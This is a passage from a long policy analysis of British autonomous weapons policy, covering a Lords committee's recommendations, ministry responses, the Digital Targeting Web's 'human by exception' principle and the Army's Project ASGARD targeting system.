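The claim that a definition would date quickly is the weakest of these. The US defence department has used essentially the same definition since 2012, throughout the rise of modern machine learning. It has lasted because it describes what a weapon does after activation, not how the software works, and the committee's definition has the same form. The ministry's 2017 definition did age badly, but because it described a machine able to understand a commander's intentions. Officials have written two more definitions of autonomous systems for other purposes since 2024, so they evidently accept having to revise them. The committee would also have accepted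 a provisional definition. Earl Attlee, a Conservative peer who sided with the ministry on this, feared that a definition might leave out some unforeseen development. The committee's wording is more likely to be too broad, since its "partially" autonomous category would probably include homing missiles that navies have carried for half a century.

The argument about negotiations is better. A treaty needs to say what it covers, and the committee did want an international agreement that prohibited some weapons, so ministers had reason to connect a definition with a ban. But the committee's test for prohibition was whether a weapon could comply with the law, and plenty of weapons that meet its definition of "fully" autonomous would pass that test. The American example also weakens the ministry's argument, because the United States has a definition and still allows its forces to field autonomous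 weapons after a senior-level review. Britain could have adopted a definition and stated that it was for domestic use. In March 2023 it had co-sponsored draft articles on "autonomous weapon systems" at the UN, so it was already negotiating about a category that it would not define at home.

Suppose engineers build the drone that hunts guns in the wood so that it can work alone, but lock it so that an operator has to approve each attack. Under the committee's wording it is arguably "fully" autonomous, because it "can" attack without further intervention once somebody removes the lock. Ministers think it absurd to treat such a drone like one that already hunts alone. Yet Parliament has good reason to want to know about it, because removing the lock may take only a software update. A definition could deal with both concerns by separating what a weapon is able to do from what its users are permitted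 to let it do.

Noam Lubell, a law professor, raised a more basic objection in evidence to the inquiry, published by UK Parliament. He preferred principles and rules that apply "regardless of how we define them", partly because problems may start earlier in the targeting cycle, when software identifies objects. He is right that no definition of an autonomous weapon would help an officer who has 45 seconds to consider each recommendation from a targeting program. But rules still have to specify what they cover, and the 2022 policy covers weapons that "identify, select and attack" targets, which is very close to the committee's definition. The ministry was therefore already using the category but refused to call it "autonomous".

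The most likely reason the government did not accept the committee's definition is that it wanted to keep its assurance that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons. If ministers had accepted it, someone would immediately have asked about Phalanx, the Royal Navy's anti-missile gun. They could perhaps have argued that shooting down a missile with nobody aboard isn't "lethal force", but they would still have had to withdraw or explain the assurance. Lord Clement-Jones told the House in 2024 that the lack of a definition "allows for the assertion" that Britain has no such systems.

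The committee had the stronger argument, although its wording needed work that the ministry could have done. Adopting a definition would have made it harder for ministers to reassure people with a phrase whose meaning they control, without taking any weapon out of service. Lord Minto, the defence minister who answered the debate, objected that "defining them will not strengthen their lawful use", but the committee had never claimed it would.

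### Human control when the weapon attacks

The committee asked ministers to embed human control at every stage of a weapon's life, saying this was "particularly important for the selection and attacking of targets". It cited moral agency and the law, reasoning that courts and inquiries can examine human decisions afterwards and that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Members also wanted operators to understand their systems well enough to feel confident overriding them.

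Ministers said they agreed with nearly all of this. They committed to exploring a separate trade of "AI-enabled military operator", with licences and regular recertification, and noted only that an operator need not know as much about the software as an engineer. Lord Lisvane welcomed the commitment. But on selecting and attacking targets, the stage the committee had singled out, ministers restated that human involvement at many points in a system's life amounts to control, and did not promise that a person would take part in choosing the target.

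Lord Minto went further in the Lords, saying that the ministry would always have "context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control". By saying "therefore", he assumed what the committee was trying to establish. Boardman and McNeish warn of "nominal" control, which is also a form of human involvement. Baroness Hodgson, a member of the committee, gave an example in the same debate. According to press reports, Israeli forces in Gaza had used a system called Lavender to identify thousands of targets, and people had considered each for about 20 seconds.

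The committee listed the right factors for assessing human involvement, including the system's transparency, the operator's training, and "when, where and for how long" the weapon is deployed. It also acknowledged that someone should set a minimum level of human involvement, but it left that to the ministry and proposed no minimum of its own, even for one type of weapon. Ministers could therefore accept the recommendation in full without telling officers whether six hours, for example, is too long to let a weapon search an area.

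### A treaty, and AI in nuclear command

The committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. It wanted states to agree on what makes such a weapon lawful and to prohibit the rest, with Britain taking the lead, but it did not insist on a binding treaty. Ministers declined, and Lord Minto told peers that a swift agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries". The government described existing law as effective and neutral about technology. It preferred to continue in the UN talks, where Britain had just agreed to a mandate to draft "elements of an instrument" without settling what kind of instrument it would be.

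Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, whoever or whatever carries them out. But it has no rule on how much of the decision a person must take, which is what the committee wanted states to agree on. The fear that enemies will sign an agreement and then break it is reasonable, but it applies to most of the law of war. The Earl of Erroll made this argument against restricting Britain, citing the ban on cluster munitions, which some serious military powers, including an ally, had not joined. Yet he said he agreed with that ban "absolutely" because of what the bombs leave behind for civilians. Lord Hamilton, who had signed the committee's report, thought the recommendation pointless because he was certain nothing would come of it.

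On nuclear weapons, the committee wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in command, control and communications. These cover the sensors and analysts that warn of an attack, the links to leaders and submarines, and the machinery for giving the order. Members worried that AI would leave less time for a decision. They also worried that an enemy might hack it or corrupt its training data, and that people might take its output for fact when it was only a statistical correlation. But they recognised possible benefits, and when Lord Lisvane opened the debate he listed better early warning, easier cross-checking of intelligence and stronger protection against cyberattack.

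The government promised to keep "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and said that it was pressing other nuclear states to promise the same. Technology's Legal Edge pointed out that this falls short of a ban on AI. The promise rules out a machine deciding to launch, but the ministry can still use AI at every step before that decision.

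Lord Stevens, a crossbench peer, brought up Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who decided in 1983 that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. The example is a good one because it shows what is missing from the government's promise. Petrov had no political control, but his job was to judge the sensor data before it reached the people who did. If software had been doing his job and had reported the attack as genuine, the Soviet leaders would still have had full control, but they would have been acting on false information.

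Even so, a complete ban may be too broad. It would rule out software that detects intruders on a communications network, and possibly software that catches faulty sensors. Lord Erroll wondered whether AI might have spotted a false alarm sooner than a person. Britain is also under less time pressure than some nuclear states, since it keeps its missiles at sea, where they should survive a first strike. Neither the committee nor ministers proposed a narrower ban on letting AI alone confirm an attack or pass on an order, which would have met most of the committee's concerns.

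### Testing, legal review and buying

The committee accepted that it "may be impossible" to test an autonomous weapon against everything it could meet in war. It therefore asked for standards on matters such as data quality, reliability and how people work with the machine. Ministers agreed that testing must be rigorous, called their existing procedures robust, and promised to review them. They also accepted that a model may need to be retrained and tested again when its surroundings change.

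Legal review was harder to settle, because a weapon may change after it has been reviewed. The committee wanted ministers to show Parliament that their Article 36 reviews work for weapons that keep learning in service, and to set thresholds for a new review. Ministers replied that a new review would be appropriate after "material changes" to a weapon. Engineers might, for example, retrain a drone's classifier every week because the enemy keeps altering its camouflage nets. Each update would be small, but after six months the drone might recognise quite different things as guns. Ministers did not indicate which of those updates, if any, would require a new review.

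Members were more scathing about procurement. Salerno-Garthwaite reported in *Lords* (2023) that they thought the ministry needed a "complete reset". When James Cartlidge, then the minister responsible, gave evidence on 7 September 2023, Lord Lisvane read him a Commons committee's verdict that procurement was "highly bureaucratic, overly stratified, far too ponderous". According to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Cartlidge and his officials replied that a new process had cut the average time to sign a contract from about 240 days to 120, and that the ministry now aimed to deliver conventional equipment within five years and software within three. Cartlidge wanted to accept equipment that met about 70% of what the forces asked for and improve it in service, rather than wait for it to be perfect.

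That is sensible for a lorry, but for a weapon that chooses targets it depends on what the missing 30% includes. The weapon could be fielded before it has a better radio, but not before it can tell a tractor from a self-propelled gun. Each improvement to the targeting software would also need testing, and perhaps legal review, faster than either process was designed to work.

The ministry needs staff who can judge suppliers' claims. When Baroness Doocey pressed officials on pay, Paul Lincoln, the second permanent secretary, conceded that some AI staff might earn half of what a private company would offer, or less. The committee concluded that this "cannot be allowed to continue". It had also heard that the ministry might not be able to inspect a supplier's training data, in which case even well-paid staff could not properly check the supplier's claims. Ministers replied that they would look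 at pay allowances and at contract terms requiring "appropriate levels of model transparency". The committee had also asked for an independent committee to overhaul procurement, but ministers said they would consider an independent body to advise on it.

### Parliament and the public

Lord Lisvane told the House that autonomous weapons need "democratic endorsement" in a society like Britain. Parliament needs time and information to give it, and the committee insisted that ministers must not use secrecy "to sidestep accountability". Ministers agreed that accountability was "of paramount importance" and offered closed briefings on secret programmes. Lord Lisvane complained that they had accepted the principle without showing how it would work. Ministers were less receptive to involving the public, explaining that the ministry does not usually consult it.

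The committee also wanted annual figures for spending on AI in defence. Ministers said these would be extremely hard to produce because AI is part of larger systems, much as it is part of a smartphone. Two months later Lord Minto nevertheless told peers that the ministry had spent more than £54m on AI research in the previous financial year and £115m over three years. He estimated AI-related activity outside pure research at about £400m. Lord Stevens thought the ministry was right to resist regular publication, since AI would soon be in everything. The ministry's difficulty is real, but rough annual estimates like Lord Minto's would still have let Parliament follow the trend in spending.

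Members wrote that they had not found the ministry's claims about its transparency to be true. The ministry acted on this criticism, and by April 2024 it had published the minutes of all six meetings of its AI ethics panel, along with the panel's membership and terms of reference.

### Too cautious, or not cautious enough?

Peers debated the report on 19 April 2024. Computer Weekly described a split between those who wanted much more caution and those who wanted less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries. Some of the speakers most impatient with restraint had signed the report.

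Lord Houghton, who declared that he advised three companies with an interest in defence AI, complained of "technical doom-mongers" among the witnesses. Others, he said, seemed to make a living by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical one. He asked the minister to ensure that "undue caution" did not delay progress. He also thought that people would nearly always be the deciding factor in lethal force where ethical or legal constraints applied, and called the need to preserve this perhaps the committee's most important finding. Lord Hamilton was relieved that his colleagues had not proved to be Luddites, as he had feared. He cited Phalanx, which he supposed was protecting sailors in the Red Sea from Houthi missiles at that moment. The Stop Killer Robots campaigners had told the committee that their objections did not apply to Phalanx, which suggests that the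 two sides disagree less about ship defences than either tends to admit.

Lord Stevens, who had not sat on the committee, wanted Parliament to tolerate more risk in trials and thought it a mistake to regulate AI as though it were a separate kind of weapon. He urged the Royal Navy to "continue to proceed with speed". Most of his examples were mine-hunting, submarine detection and missile defence, which make a good case for speed at sea but a much weaker one for drones that search a town.

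Earl Attlee illustrated the dilemma by imagining an officer in charge of a drone that finds an enemy armoured unit. The vehicles are parked in a tight square in the open, without camouflage, and their crews are sitting round campfires a few hundred metres away. The officer read an intelligence summary that morning about collapsing morale, so he realises that the unit has given up and holds his fire. A drone acting alone might detect only the tanks. The officer's judgement matters even more than Attlee suggested, because the law allows attacks on soldiers at rest but not on those who have surrendered, and the picture from the drone could be the same in both cases.

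Attlee then argued that an army fighting for survival would have to let its drones attack on their own anyway, "absent any relevant treaty", because jamming would make remotely controlled ones useless. Lord Clement-Jones remarked that Attlee had, in a sense, argued against himself. That is a little unfair, since a commander can know that a weapon will make terrible mistakes and still judge that losing the war would be worse. But Attlee's reasoning weakens the government's position on a treaty. If nothing short of an international rule could stop desperate armies from using such weapons, national policies like Britain's will probably be abandoned in the kind of war for which Britain is now buying drones. Attlee also assumed that jamming leaves no alternative, although fibre-optic cables and lock-on software sometimes provide one.

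On the other side, the Bishop of Newcastle quoted an intelligence officer's description of targeting by software: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier". Lord Holmes wanted legislation and more public engagement. He credited the Warnock commission's engagement with the public over IVF with making the treatment a normal part of life. Lord Clement-Jones asked how the law of war applied to AI targeting systems and how a new treaty would threaten British interests. Lord Minto said he had run out of time and would reply to him in writing.

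Baroness Anderson, speaking for Labour, then in opposition, said that the lack of an agreed definition "must make conversations harder" with partners, including industry. She asked whether the government would at least consider an agreed framework if it would not adopt a definition, and how people would stay accountable if some weapons became fully autonomous, "as seems increasingly likely". Labour won the general election less than three months later and became responsible for both issues.

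### What had changed by autumn 2026

Ministers turned several of their promises into internal procedure. They have maintained most of their refusals through a change of governing party and several changes of defence secretary.

| The committee's request | Answer in February 2024 | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An official definition of autonomous weapons | Declined | Still none. The ministry has defined "autonomous" systems in two different ways outside weapons policy |
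| Human control at every stage, above all in selecting and attacking targets | Accepted, but counted across a system's whole life | JSP 936, the ministry's directive on AI, makes teams record where human involvement takes place. There is no public minimum |
| Swift agreement on an international instrument | Declined, in favour of the existing UN talks | No treaty |
| A ban on AI in nuclear command | Declined, with a promise of human political control | No international ban |
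| Standards for testing | Accepted, through a review of existing procedures | JSP 936 sets general duties for all military AI. Its second part, with the risk toolkit, is not public |
| Thresholds for a new legal review | Partly accepted: a new review after "material changes" | JSP 936 requires teams to reconsider human involvement when a system's use changes, which is a separate matter from legal review |
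| An independent committee to overhaul procurement | Partly accepted: ministers would examine options | A National Armaments Director, whom Labour had promised in the 2024 debate, now runs most of the buying from inside the ministry |
| Annual figures for AI spending | Not accepted, though ministers would look for ways to give a better picture | The 2026 investment plan has totals for autonomous systems and for the Digital Targeting Web, but these are not figures for AI |
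| More openness about the ethics panel | Accepted | The ministry published the panel's first six sets of minutes by April 2024 |
| A larger role for Parliament | Accepted in principle, without a mechanism | Occasional inquiries and meetings |

JSP 936 is the most substantial result. Ministers had promised it for early 2024 and published its first part that November. It creates new duties that engineers on drone projects will notice, though these will be mostly invisible to people outside the ministry.

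Parliament has done little to follow up on the report. The Lords appointed the committee only for a special inquiry, so it did not continue afterwards to check whether ministers kept their word. Lord Mitchell, another member of the committee, had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep its findings up to date, and told the House that the government had "totally ignored" the request. Events did move quickly. The report mentions the chipmaker Nvidia only in a single footnote, but by the time of the debate Nvidia was the third most valuable company on the American stock market.

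According to its UK Parliament report, a sub-committee of the Commons Defence Committee later examined AI in defence but concentrated on procurement, skills and data, and chose not to repeat the Lords' work on autonomous weapons. Emma Lewell-Buck, who spoke for the sub-committee in the Commons, said in answer to Sir Julian Lewis MP that it had not been able to get all the information it wanted and still had no clear picture of what the ministry was doing with AI. Lewis reproduced the exchange on his website in *Defence Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2025 officers from the ministry attended an evidence session on AI-enabled weapons, according to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in Military and Defence* (2026). Such groups are informal and cannot require a minister to appear or answer.

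## The Digital Targeting Web and human intervention "by exception"

The Digital Targeting Web is mostly decision support, so the 2022 policy's requirement for weapons does not clearly apply to it. But the ministry wants the web to be central to how British forces fight, and its software will influence which targets commanders see and in what order. On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published slides, which the ministry had released under freedom of information, in which officials described the design as "autonomous by default, human by exception". That description is alarming if it refers to the decision to strike, though unremarkable if it refers to moving data between headquarters.

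### Where people sit in the network

POST, Parliament's science and technology office, said in a May 2026 briefing that the web will be a series of connected systems rather than a single one. It will link "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". A sensor may be a satellite, a radar or a soldier with a radio. An effector is whatever acts on the target, usually a weapon but sometimes a jammer or a cyberattack. Deciders work out what the sensors have found and what to do about it, and people and software can share this job.

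The ministry's laboratory, Dstl, has written algorithms that assign surveillance tasks to sensors as targets appear or sensors become free. If a radar traced shells back to the wood with the four guns, for instance, software could send the nearest drone to look before any analyst asked. Dstl also has a prototype for the deciders, in which headquarters staff work alongside several AI agents.

The fullest list of what the software should do is in the Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a catalogue of unsolved problems for companies that might want to help. Together with the accounts from Dstl and POST, it gives roughly this division of work:

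| Step | What software would do | What a person would do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Allocate surveillance tasks and redirect drones as the situation changes | Not specified |
| Identifying targets | Combine all sources, pick out targets and present them to users | "Validate" the output |
| Ranking targets | Order them by risk and the aims of the mission | Receive the recommendations |
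| Choosing a weapon | Match the target to the best weapon nearby | Shape and authorise a course of action |
| Ordering the strike | Not specified | Give the order, in one of POST's two examples |

In that example, several drones approach a British base on an island. A ship shoots some of them down and its data goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to destroy the rest. In the other example, a radar picks up a suspected tank and a commander learns that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position and the system matches it to a weapon. The example ends before anybody orders a strike.

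### Money and deadlines

In 2025 ministers promised £1bn for the web. They then allocated it £1.8bn over four years in the investment plan, including £740m for connecting sensors, deciders and weapons. Spending will probably keep rising after that. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that at least £17bn will go on the web and the "digital backbone", the networks and cloud services on which it will run, between 2030 and 2035. It isn't clear how much of that sum is for targeting.

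The government has committed to a basic working version by the end of 2026 and, according to RUSI's 2025 commentary *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, to full operational capability a year later. The UK Commando Force has tested a first version in Norway, and an air vice-marshal told Janes in March 2026 to expect an "incremental uplift" by the end of the year. In the RUSI commentary, Noah Sylvia and Laurence Thomson pointed out that the teams would have no dedicated money until 2027, the year the finished web was due, and that officials had set no measurable outcome beyond more scale, pace and precision by 2030.

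Cyber and Specialist Operations Command leads work on the Digital Targeting Web and can coordinate the Army, Navy and RAF, but has little power to compel them. Each service is developing its own targeting systems, such as the Army's Project ASGARD, which the web is supposed to connect. The services could therefore give people quite different roles in an attack even though they share the same data. In his later RUSI study, *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published ten days before the Bureau's report, Sylvia judged that the foundations were strong but recommended giving the web's leaders more authority. He also asked the ministry to publish the web's architecture and standards.

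### What the slides cover

A slightly different version of the phrase, "automation by default, human by exception", had been public since August, when Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) quoted it in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*. It came from the slides of a March 2026 industry day, where the ministry's Defence Targeting Enterprise had listed it among its strategic principles.

Under the definitions in JSP 936, "automation by default" is the milder claim, because an automated system only follows pre-programmed rules. But both versions of the phrase call for human intervention "by exception", and neither limits this to particular functions. Officials presented it as a principle for targeting in general, so it could apply to anything from moving a file to ordering a strike.

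The slides were a briefing for companies, not orders to the armed forces, and they do not override the 2022 policy, JSP 936 or the rules of engagement. They still matter because engineers build what they think the customer wants. If a company expects people to step in only occasionally, it will design the screens, the staffing and the time allowed for each case accordingly. A commander who later wants to look at every target may find that the system does not give her the information or time to do so.

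The Ministry of Defence's Challenge Book, published the same month, takes a similar position. One of its guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". It calls for operations at machine speed, "policy-as-code" (rules written so that software can apply them), and audit trails that nobody can alter. These would help an investigator after a bad strike, but they don't ensure that a person reviews the decision beforehand.

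The book's one direct statement about the human role is badly worded. For the part of the web that uses AI to shorten the targeting cycle, officials wrote that humans "need to remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that humans assist and something else decides. They probably meant that the AI should assist, because in the scenario that follows, software makes recommendations and operators check them against the rules of engagement. The wording matters because companies will use the book to design a targeting system.

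Another principle on the slides was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues think this misunderstands what safeguards are for, since legal reviews and technical checks are extra steps that take time. They are mostly right, although some safeguards do save time. If lawyers agree on a list of protected sites before a war, for example, nobody has to argue about those sites during it. But a check on a particular target can't make the strike on that target faster, so an official who took the principle seriously would have a reason to remove checks that were working as intended.

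The RUSI researchers, whose project received money from Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, also heard from the ministry. One senior policymaker said modern targeting policy is "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. Policy officials said they wanted more speed and capacity "while maintaining quality". Practitioners were less sure, and lacked a common understanding of how their own jobs would change. Some doubted that such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards were needed, often because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by the same rules. The ministry's AI ethics panel had already asked officials to explain more clearly the role of the human as "a legal and moral point/node", according to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025).

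### Two readings of "human by exception"

The principle of human intervention "by exception" can be read reassuringly, as applying only to routine data handling. Data sits on separate networks with separate rules, and analysts lose hours to what officials call "manual data wrangling". Software could fetch the drone video, match it to the radar track and show both on one map without taking a judgement away from anyone. The officer might have more time to think about the farmhouse, and people would still decide whether to strike.

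On the other reading, software takes most of the decisions in the targeting cycle and people see only the awkward cases.

POST, which acknowledged the Ministry of Defence's help with its briefing, supports the first reading. It called the web a decision-support system for human operators, and in its example of the island base, people give the order. In the ministry's own scenarios, decision-makers "authorise courses of action" and operators validate what the AI produces. None of these scenarios shows software ordering an attack.

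The second reading matches the slide's plain wording and fits the technology. Tollast and colleagues describe a roaming drone that investigates something a satellite has detected and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit. They note that no human would be involved in this chain. A gun crew might still have to load and fire, but they would know only the target's location. Because the web is meant to provide all the connections, only a rule or a deliberate pause would prevent such a chain.

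The documents support the first reading for the order to strike and the second for much of what comes before it. Under the ministry's published plans, software would do most of the work of finding the guns in the wood, identifying them, ranking them and picking a launcher, and a person would approve the result. Officials can therefore truthfully say that a human makes the decision to strike, but critics would also be right that software makes most of the decisions leading up to it.

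Human control over the final decision to strike is not guaranteed either. Officials have described scenarios in which people order strikes, but they have not promised that people always will, and the 2022 policy doesn't require it. A person's approval can also be a weak safeguard. After American forces hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab early in 2026, Bloomberg reported that some staff at the US headquarters responsible had relied too much on the AI in Maven, the American targeting system. Drone Wars UK cites the report in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*.

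### Delegation to people

British targeting already works partly by exception, though the exceptions pass from one person to another. Tollast and colleagues describe the documents that govern it. A targeting directive defines who and what may be a target and who may take which decisions. Alongside the rules of engagement, separate lists name sites that forces may not strike or may strike only with restrictions. Other guidance covers who can accept a risk to civilians. A commander can approve an ordinary strike, but decisions on the most sensitive targets go up to ministers.

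This system is public in outline, but not all of its thresholds are. The ministry has released its targeting policy, JSP 900, only with redactions. In *Ceri Gibbons v The Information Commissioner & Anor*, a tribunal dismissed a man's appeal for the redacted parts of the 2015 edition.

Tollast and colleagues doubt that ministers could keep their present role in a large war. In the campaigns against terrorist groups, a planned strike might come once every few weeks, with several quicker ones a day, and ministers and senior officials got used to following sensitive operations closely. The researchers compare this with a British brigade fighting a Russian combined arms army, the task the head of the British Army has set. That army's headquarters alone would offer at least 40 to 45 targets, and one Russian army has recently also included 170 drone crews. With hundreds of strikes a day and the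 enemy jamming communications, mid-level or even junior commanders would have to approve most strikes.

Politicians may resist delegating targeting decisions just when it becomes necessary. One ministry official told the researchers that the damage from a strike now appears on social media at once, and the public demands an explanation from ministers. That will tend to make ministers less tolerant of risk. The researchers expect commanders to make mistakes that kill civilians or provoke the enemy, and ministers to suffer politically for decisions they didn't take. They think the formal process can handle delegation, and that the problem is habit and culture. They argue that ministers must either get used to delegating or "be more precise in the parameters they set out for targeting".

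Delegating to a captain is very different from delegating to software, because the captain can notice something odd about the target area and refuse to strike. But a programmer needs the same precise parameters as an officer. Suppose a minister lets junior officers approve strikes on self-propelled guns more than 500 metres from any occupied building, provided they expect no civilian casualties. Software could already apply most of that rule, and the ministry has said it wants policy as code. A reform meant to help junior officers decide would therefore also make it easier to remove them from the decision.

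Some decisions will be hard to handle this way. A mobile phone mast may help the enemy fly drones, while civilians and friendly troops also depend on it. There is also evidence from Ukraine that hunting drone crews can draw surveillance away from more important targets, such as supply depots. A junior officer, or a program, could approve many lawful strikes of this sort and achieve little. Tollast and colleagues conclude that people will have to make many targeting decisions in several stages, and that officials should temper their expectations of a massive increase in targets.

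### How "by exception" would work

Banks handle card payments by exception. Software approves nearly all of them and refers a few unusual ones to staff. The best argument for using this method in targeting is that it makes good use of people's limited attention. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes a day and officers have a combined twelve and a half hours to review them. They can spend 45 seconds on each, which is too little to judge any of them, or spend 15 minutes on each of the 50 most doubtful.

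The other 950 strikes would then go ahead without human review. If one in a hundred of them was a mistake, nine or ten strikes a day would hit the wrong target. Officers with 45 seconds to check a strike might have missed most of those mistakes too, so the difference between this system and a hurried human check is smaller than it looks. But a mistaken strike, unlike a mistaken bank payment, can't be reversed.

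Somebody first has to decide what counts as an exception. Ministers and commanders could set the broad limits, as they do now in the targeting directive and the rules of engagement. Lawyers would advise on them, and engineers would turn them into tests a computer can run. The limits might include a minimum classifier score, a maximum age for the drone video and a minimum distance from buildings. The engineers' choices would affect human oversight, because lowering the required score from 0.95 to 0.85 would let more strikes go ahead without review. The Ministry of Defence's Challenge Book contains no such limits and does not say who should set them.

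In the wood, software might refer the case to an officer if the classifier gave the guns a low score, if radar and video data conflicted, or if the farmhouse was on a list of protected sites. It might also refer any strike for which it predicted even one civilian casualty. This strict threshold would have a legal advantage, because a person would judge proportionality whenever the software predicted any civilian harm.

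All of this depends on the software detecting a problem. A database might list the farmhouse as abandoned when a family moved back in last week. The classifier recognises the guns with a score of 0.97, the sources agree, and predicted civilian casualties are zero. No test fails, so no officer sees the case. The same happens if a gunner walks out with his hands up and nobody has built a test for surrender. Such a system is good at referring cases where the software is uncertain, but the worst cases may be those where it is wrong with high confidence.

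Software can also catch what people miss. The strike on Minab reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, mostly children, and Tollast and colleagues note that it has been blamed on human error. Drone Wars UK cites a report that Palantir, the company behind Maven, has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. This seems sensible whoever takes the decision, but it would be more useful as an extra check before a person approves a strike than as a reason to skip that approval.

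When a test fails, the software needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. The officer may be asleep, busy with another case or cut off by jamming. Holding fire by default may let the guns escape, and an enemy could protect them by overloading the reviewers with decoys. But if the software proceeds by default, the referral protects nobody. The Ministry of Defence's Challenge Book calls for services that keep working over broken links and send the most urgent data first, but it does not cover what should happen to a decision that is waiting for a person when the link breaks.

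Each referral takes time, so commanders who are falling behind could loosen the thresholds so that fewer cases are referred. Software updates could also reduce referrals. If engineers retrain the classifier, a score of 0.9 may no longer mean what it did, and cases that used to reach an officer may stop reaching her even though the threshold is unchanged. The Ministry of Defence wants "continuous autonomous reviews" of updates, in which software would do part of the checking, so that the duty holder can assess the risk without long manual assurance.

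War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* points out that the nearest working example is automated air defence. Such systems complete an attack without a person, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand. A rule for all the targets in front of a brigade would be much harder to write, because it would have to cover towns, roads, farms and phone masts. The same article urges allied governments to agree now which judgements must stay human, before they fully integrate these systems. The British documents don't list those judgements.

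The United States is moving in a similar direction. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine to foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Pentagon officials said a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Monitoring puts a person on the loop, able at least to see what the AI is doing. Human intervention "by exception" could mean less than that, because an officer is in the loop only for the cases that reach her and there may be nobody watching the rest.

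Even so, a web that ordered strikes this way could comply with British policy. The sensors, software and guns would together identify, select and attack targets, so the 2022 requirement for human involvement ought to apply to the combination, even though no single part is an autonomous weapon. But officials can count "the setting of a system's operational parameters" as human involvement, and thresholds for referral are operational parameters. An officer's approval of the thresholds in the spring could therefore count as the human involvement in a strike on the wood in the autumn.

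## Project ASGARD, the Army's AI-assisted system for finding and striking targets

Project ASGARD connects drones, radars and soldiers to weapons through software that identifies targets, ranks them and suggests how to hit them. The British Army already uses it in Estonia, and for now a person still approves each strike. ASGARD is part of the Digital Targeting Web, but this approval should make it easier for the government to defend than human intervention only "by exception". How much the approval adds depends on how many targets the person has to judge and how readily they trust the software.

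### The system and its first trial

The Ministry of Defence announced ASGARD in October 2024. It is a network of several systems, and Drone Wars UK, citing an Army report, lists the main ones. Soldiers on foot carry a data system, which the Army intends for company groups (a hundred or more soldiers) and smaller units. A one-way attack drone, the DART 250, has three times the range of the Army's current rockets. A "mission support network" speeds up the steps between finding a target and striking it.

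The Army tested parts of the system in May 2025 at Spring Storm, Estonia's largest annual exercise, where it sent more than 2,500 people. Lattice, software from the American company Anduril, carried data between units. Altra, from the German company Helsing, identified targets and gave each a "fingerprint". The targets then went to PRIISM for legal review, estimates of collateral damage and the choice of weapon. It isn't clear how much of the legal review a lawyer did. An officer at the end of this chain would have received a labelled target, a suggested weapon and an estimate of collateral damage.

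The British force in Estonia was using the ASGARD approach by June 2026, according to the UK government. Ministers had spent £100m on it over two years and promised £370m over the next four. The £370m appears to include £70m for the current financial year. They want to extend the network to all the Army's crewed and uncrewed systems in the early 2030s. The ministry has described ASGARD as "backed by more than £1bn", but that is probably the sum it had promised for the whole targeting web.

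In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will compete for work on ASGARD over four years. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) lists military AI specialists such as Anduril and Helsing, established defence firms such as QinetiQ and Leonardo, and others including BT, Oracle and Deloitte. The work falls into five lots: data integration, "accelerators", applications, storage and computing near the front, and services. It isn't yet clear how much each company will earn.

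The contracts cover the "Decide" part of what the ministry calls the "Sense-Decide-Effect" cycle, so the Army is paying companies to speed up the step that depends most on human judgement. Some of that step is clerical and can be automated without loss. But with so many possible suppliers, one company may write the program that ranks targets while another designs the screen on which an officer approves them. Somebody has to test the two together, because an officer can understand the screen and still not know why the program ranked a particular target first.

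### From hours to seconds

The best-known figures for ASGARD's speed come from General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, who told journalists and companies at a briefing in July 2025 that the digital targeting chain might once have taken "hours or even days" and now took "seconds or minutes". This is the Army's own claim, not an independent measurement. Ministers repeated in the investment plan that ASGARD had shortened the time forces in Estonia need to "detect, decide and strike", but gave no times.

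Walker's figures can't cover the whole attack if the target is far away. The DART 250 has a range of 250 kilometres and flies at a little over 400 kilometres an hour, so it takes more than half an hour to reach a target at full range. An officer who spent two more minutes reviewing such a strike would lengthen the attack by only about 5%. The same drone would reach the guns in the wood, 20 kilometres away, in about three minutes, and two extra minutes could give the guns time to move. The Army could therefore spend much longer reviewing strikes on distant targets than on near ones.

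The Army may have saved the time by using software to move data faster, which can be done without giving people less time to think. If it instead shortened checks on the target, it gave up some protection for civilians. Walker's comparison fits either explanation. An exercise like the one in Estonia also can't fully test the checks, because a mistake in it doesn't kill civilians.

### Who approves an attack

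Officials at the July 2025 briefing said ASGARD had a human in the loop. Drone Wars UK cites a report in The i Paper that the system could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule this out if legal and ethical considerations changed. If the report is right, human approval is an operating choice that the Army could change without rebuilding the system.

Ministers usually answer questions about human control with the 2022 sentence on context-appropriate involvement, which does not clearly apply to ASGARD while a person approves each strike. Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the Strategic Defence Review, told MPs in July 2026 that the wider web would rank targets and allocate them to weapons. He said its data would be "managed by AI" and "supervised by clever people". Supervising a system can involve much less than approving each of its proposals.

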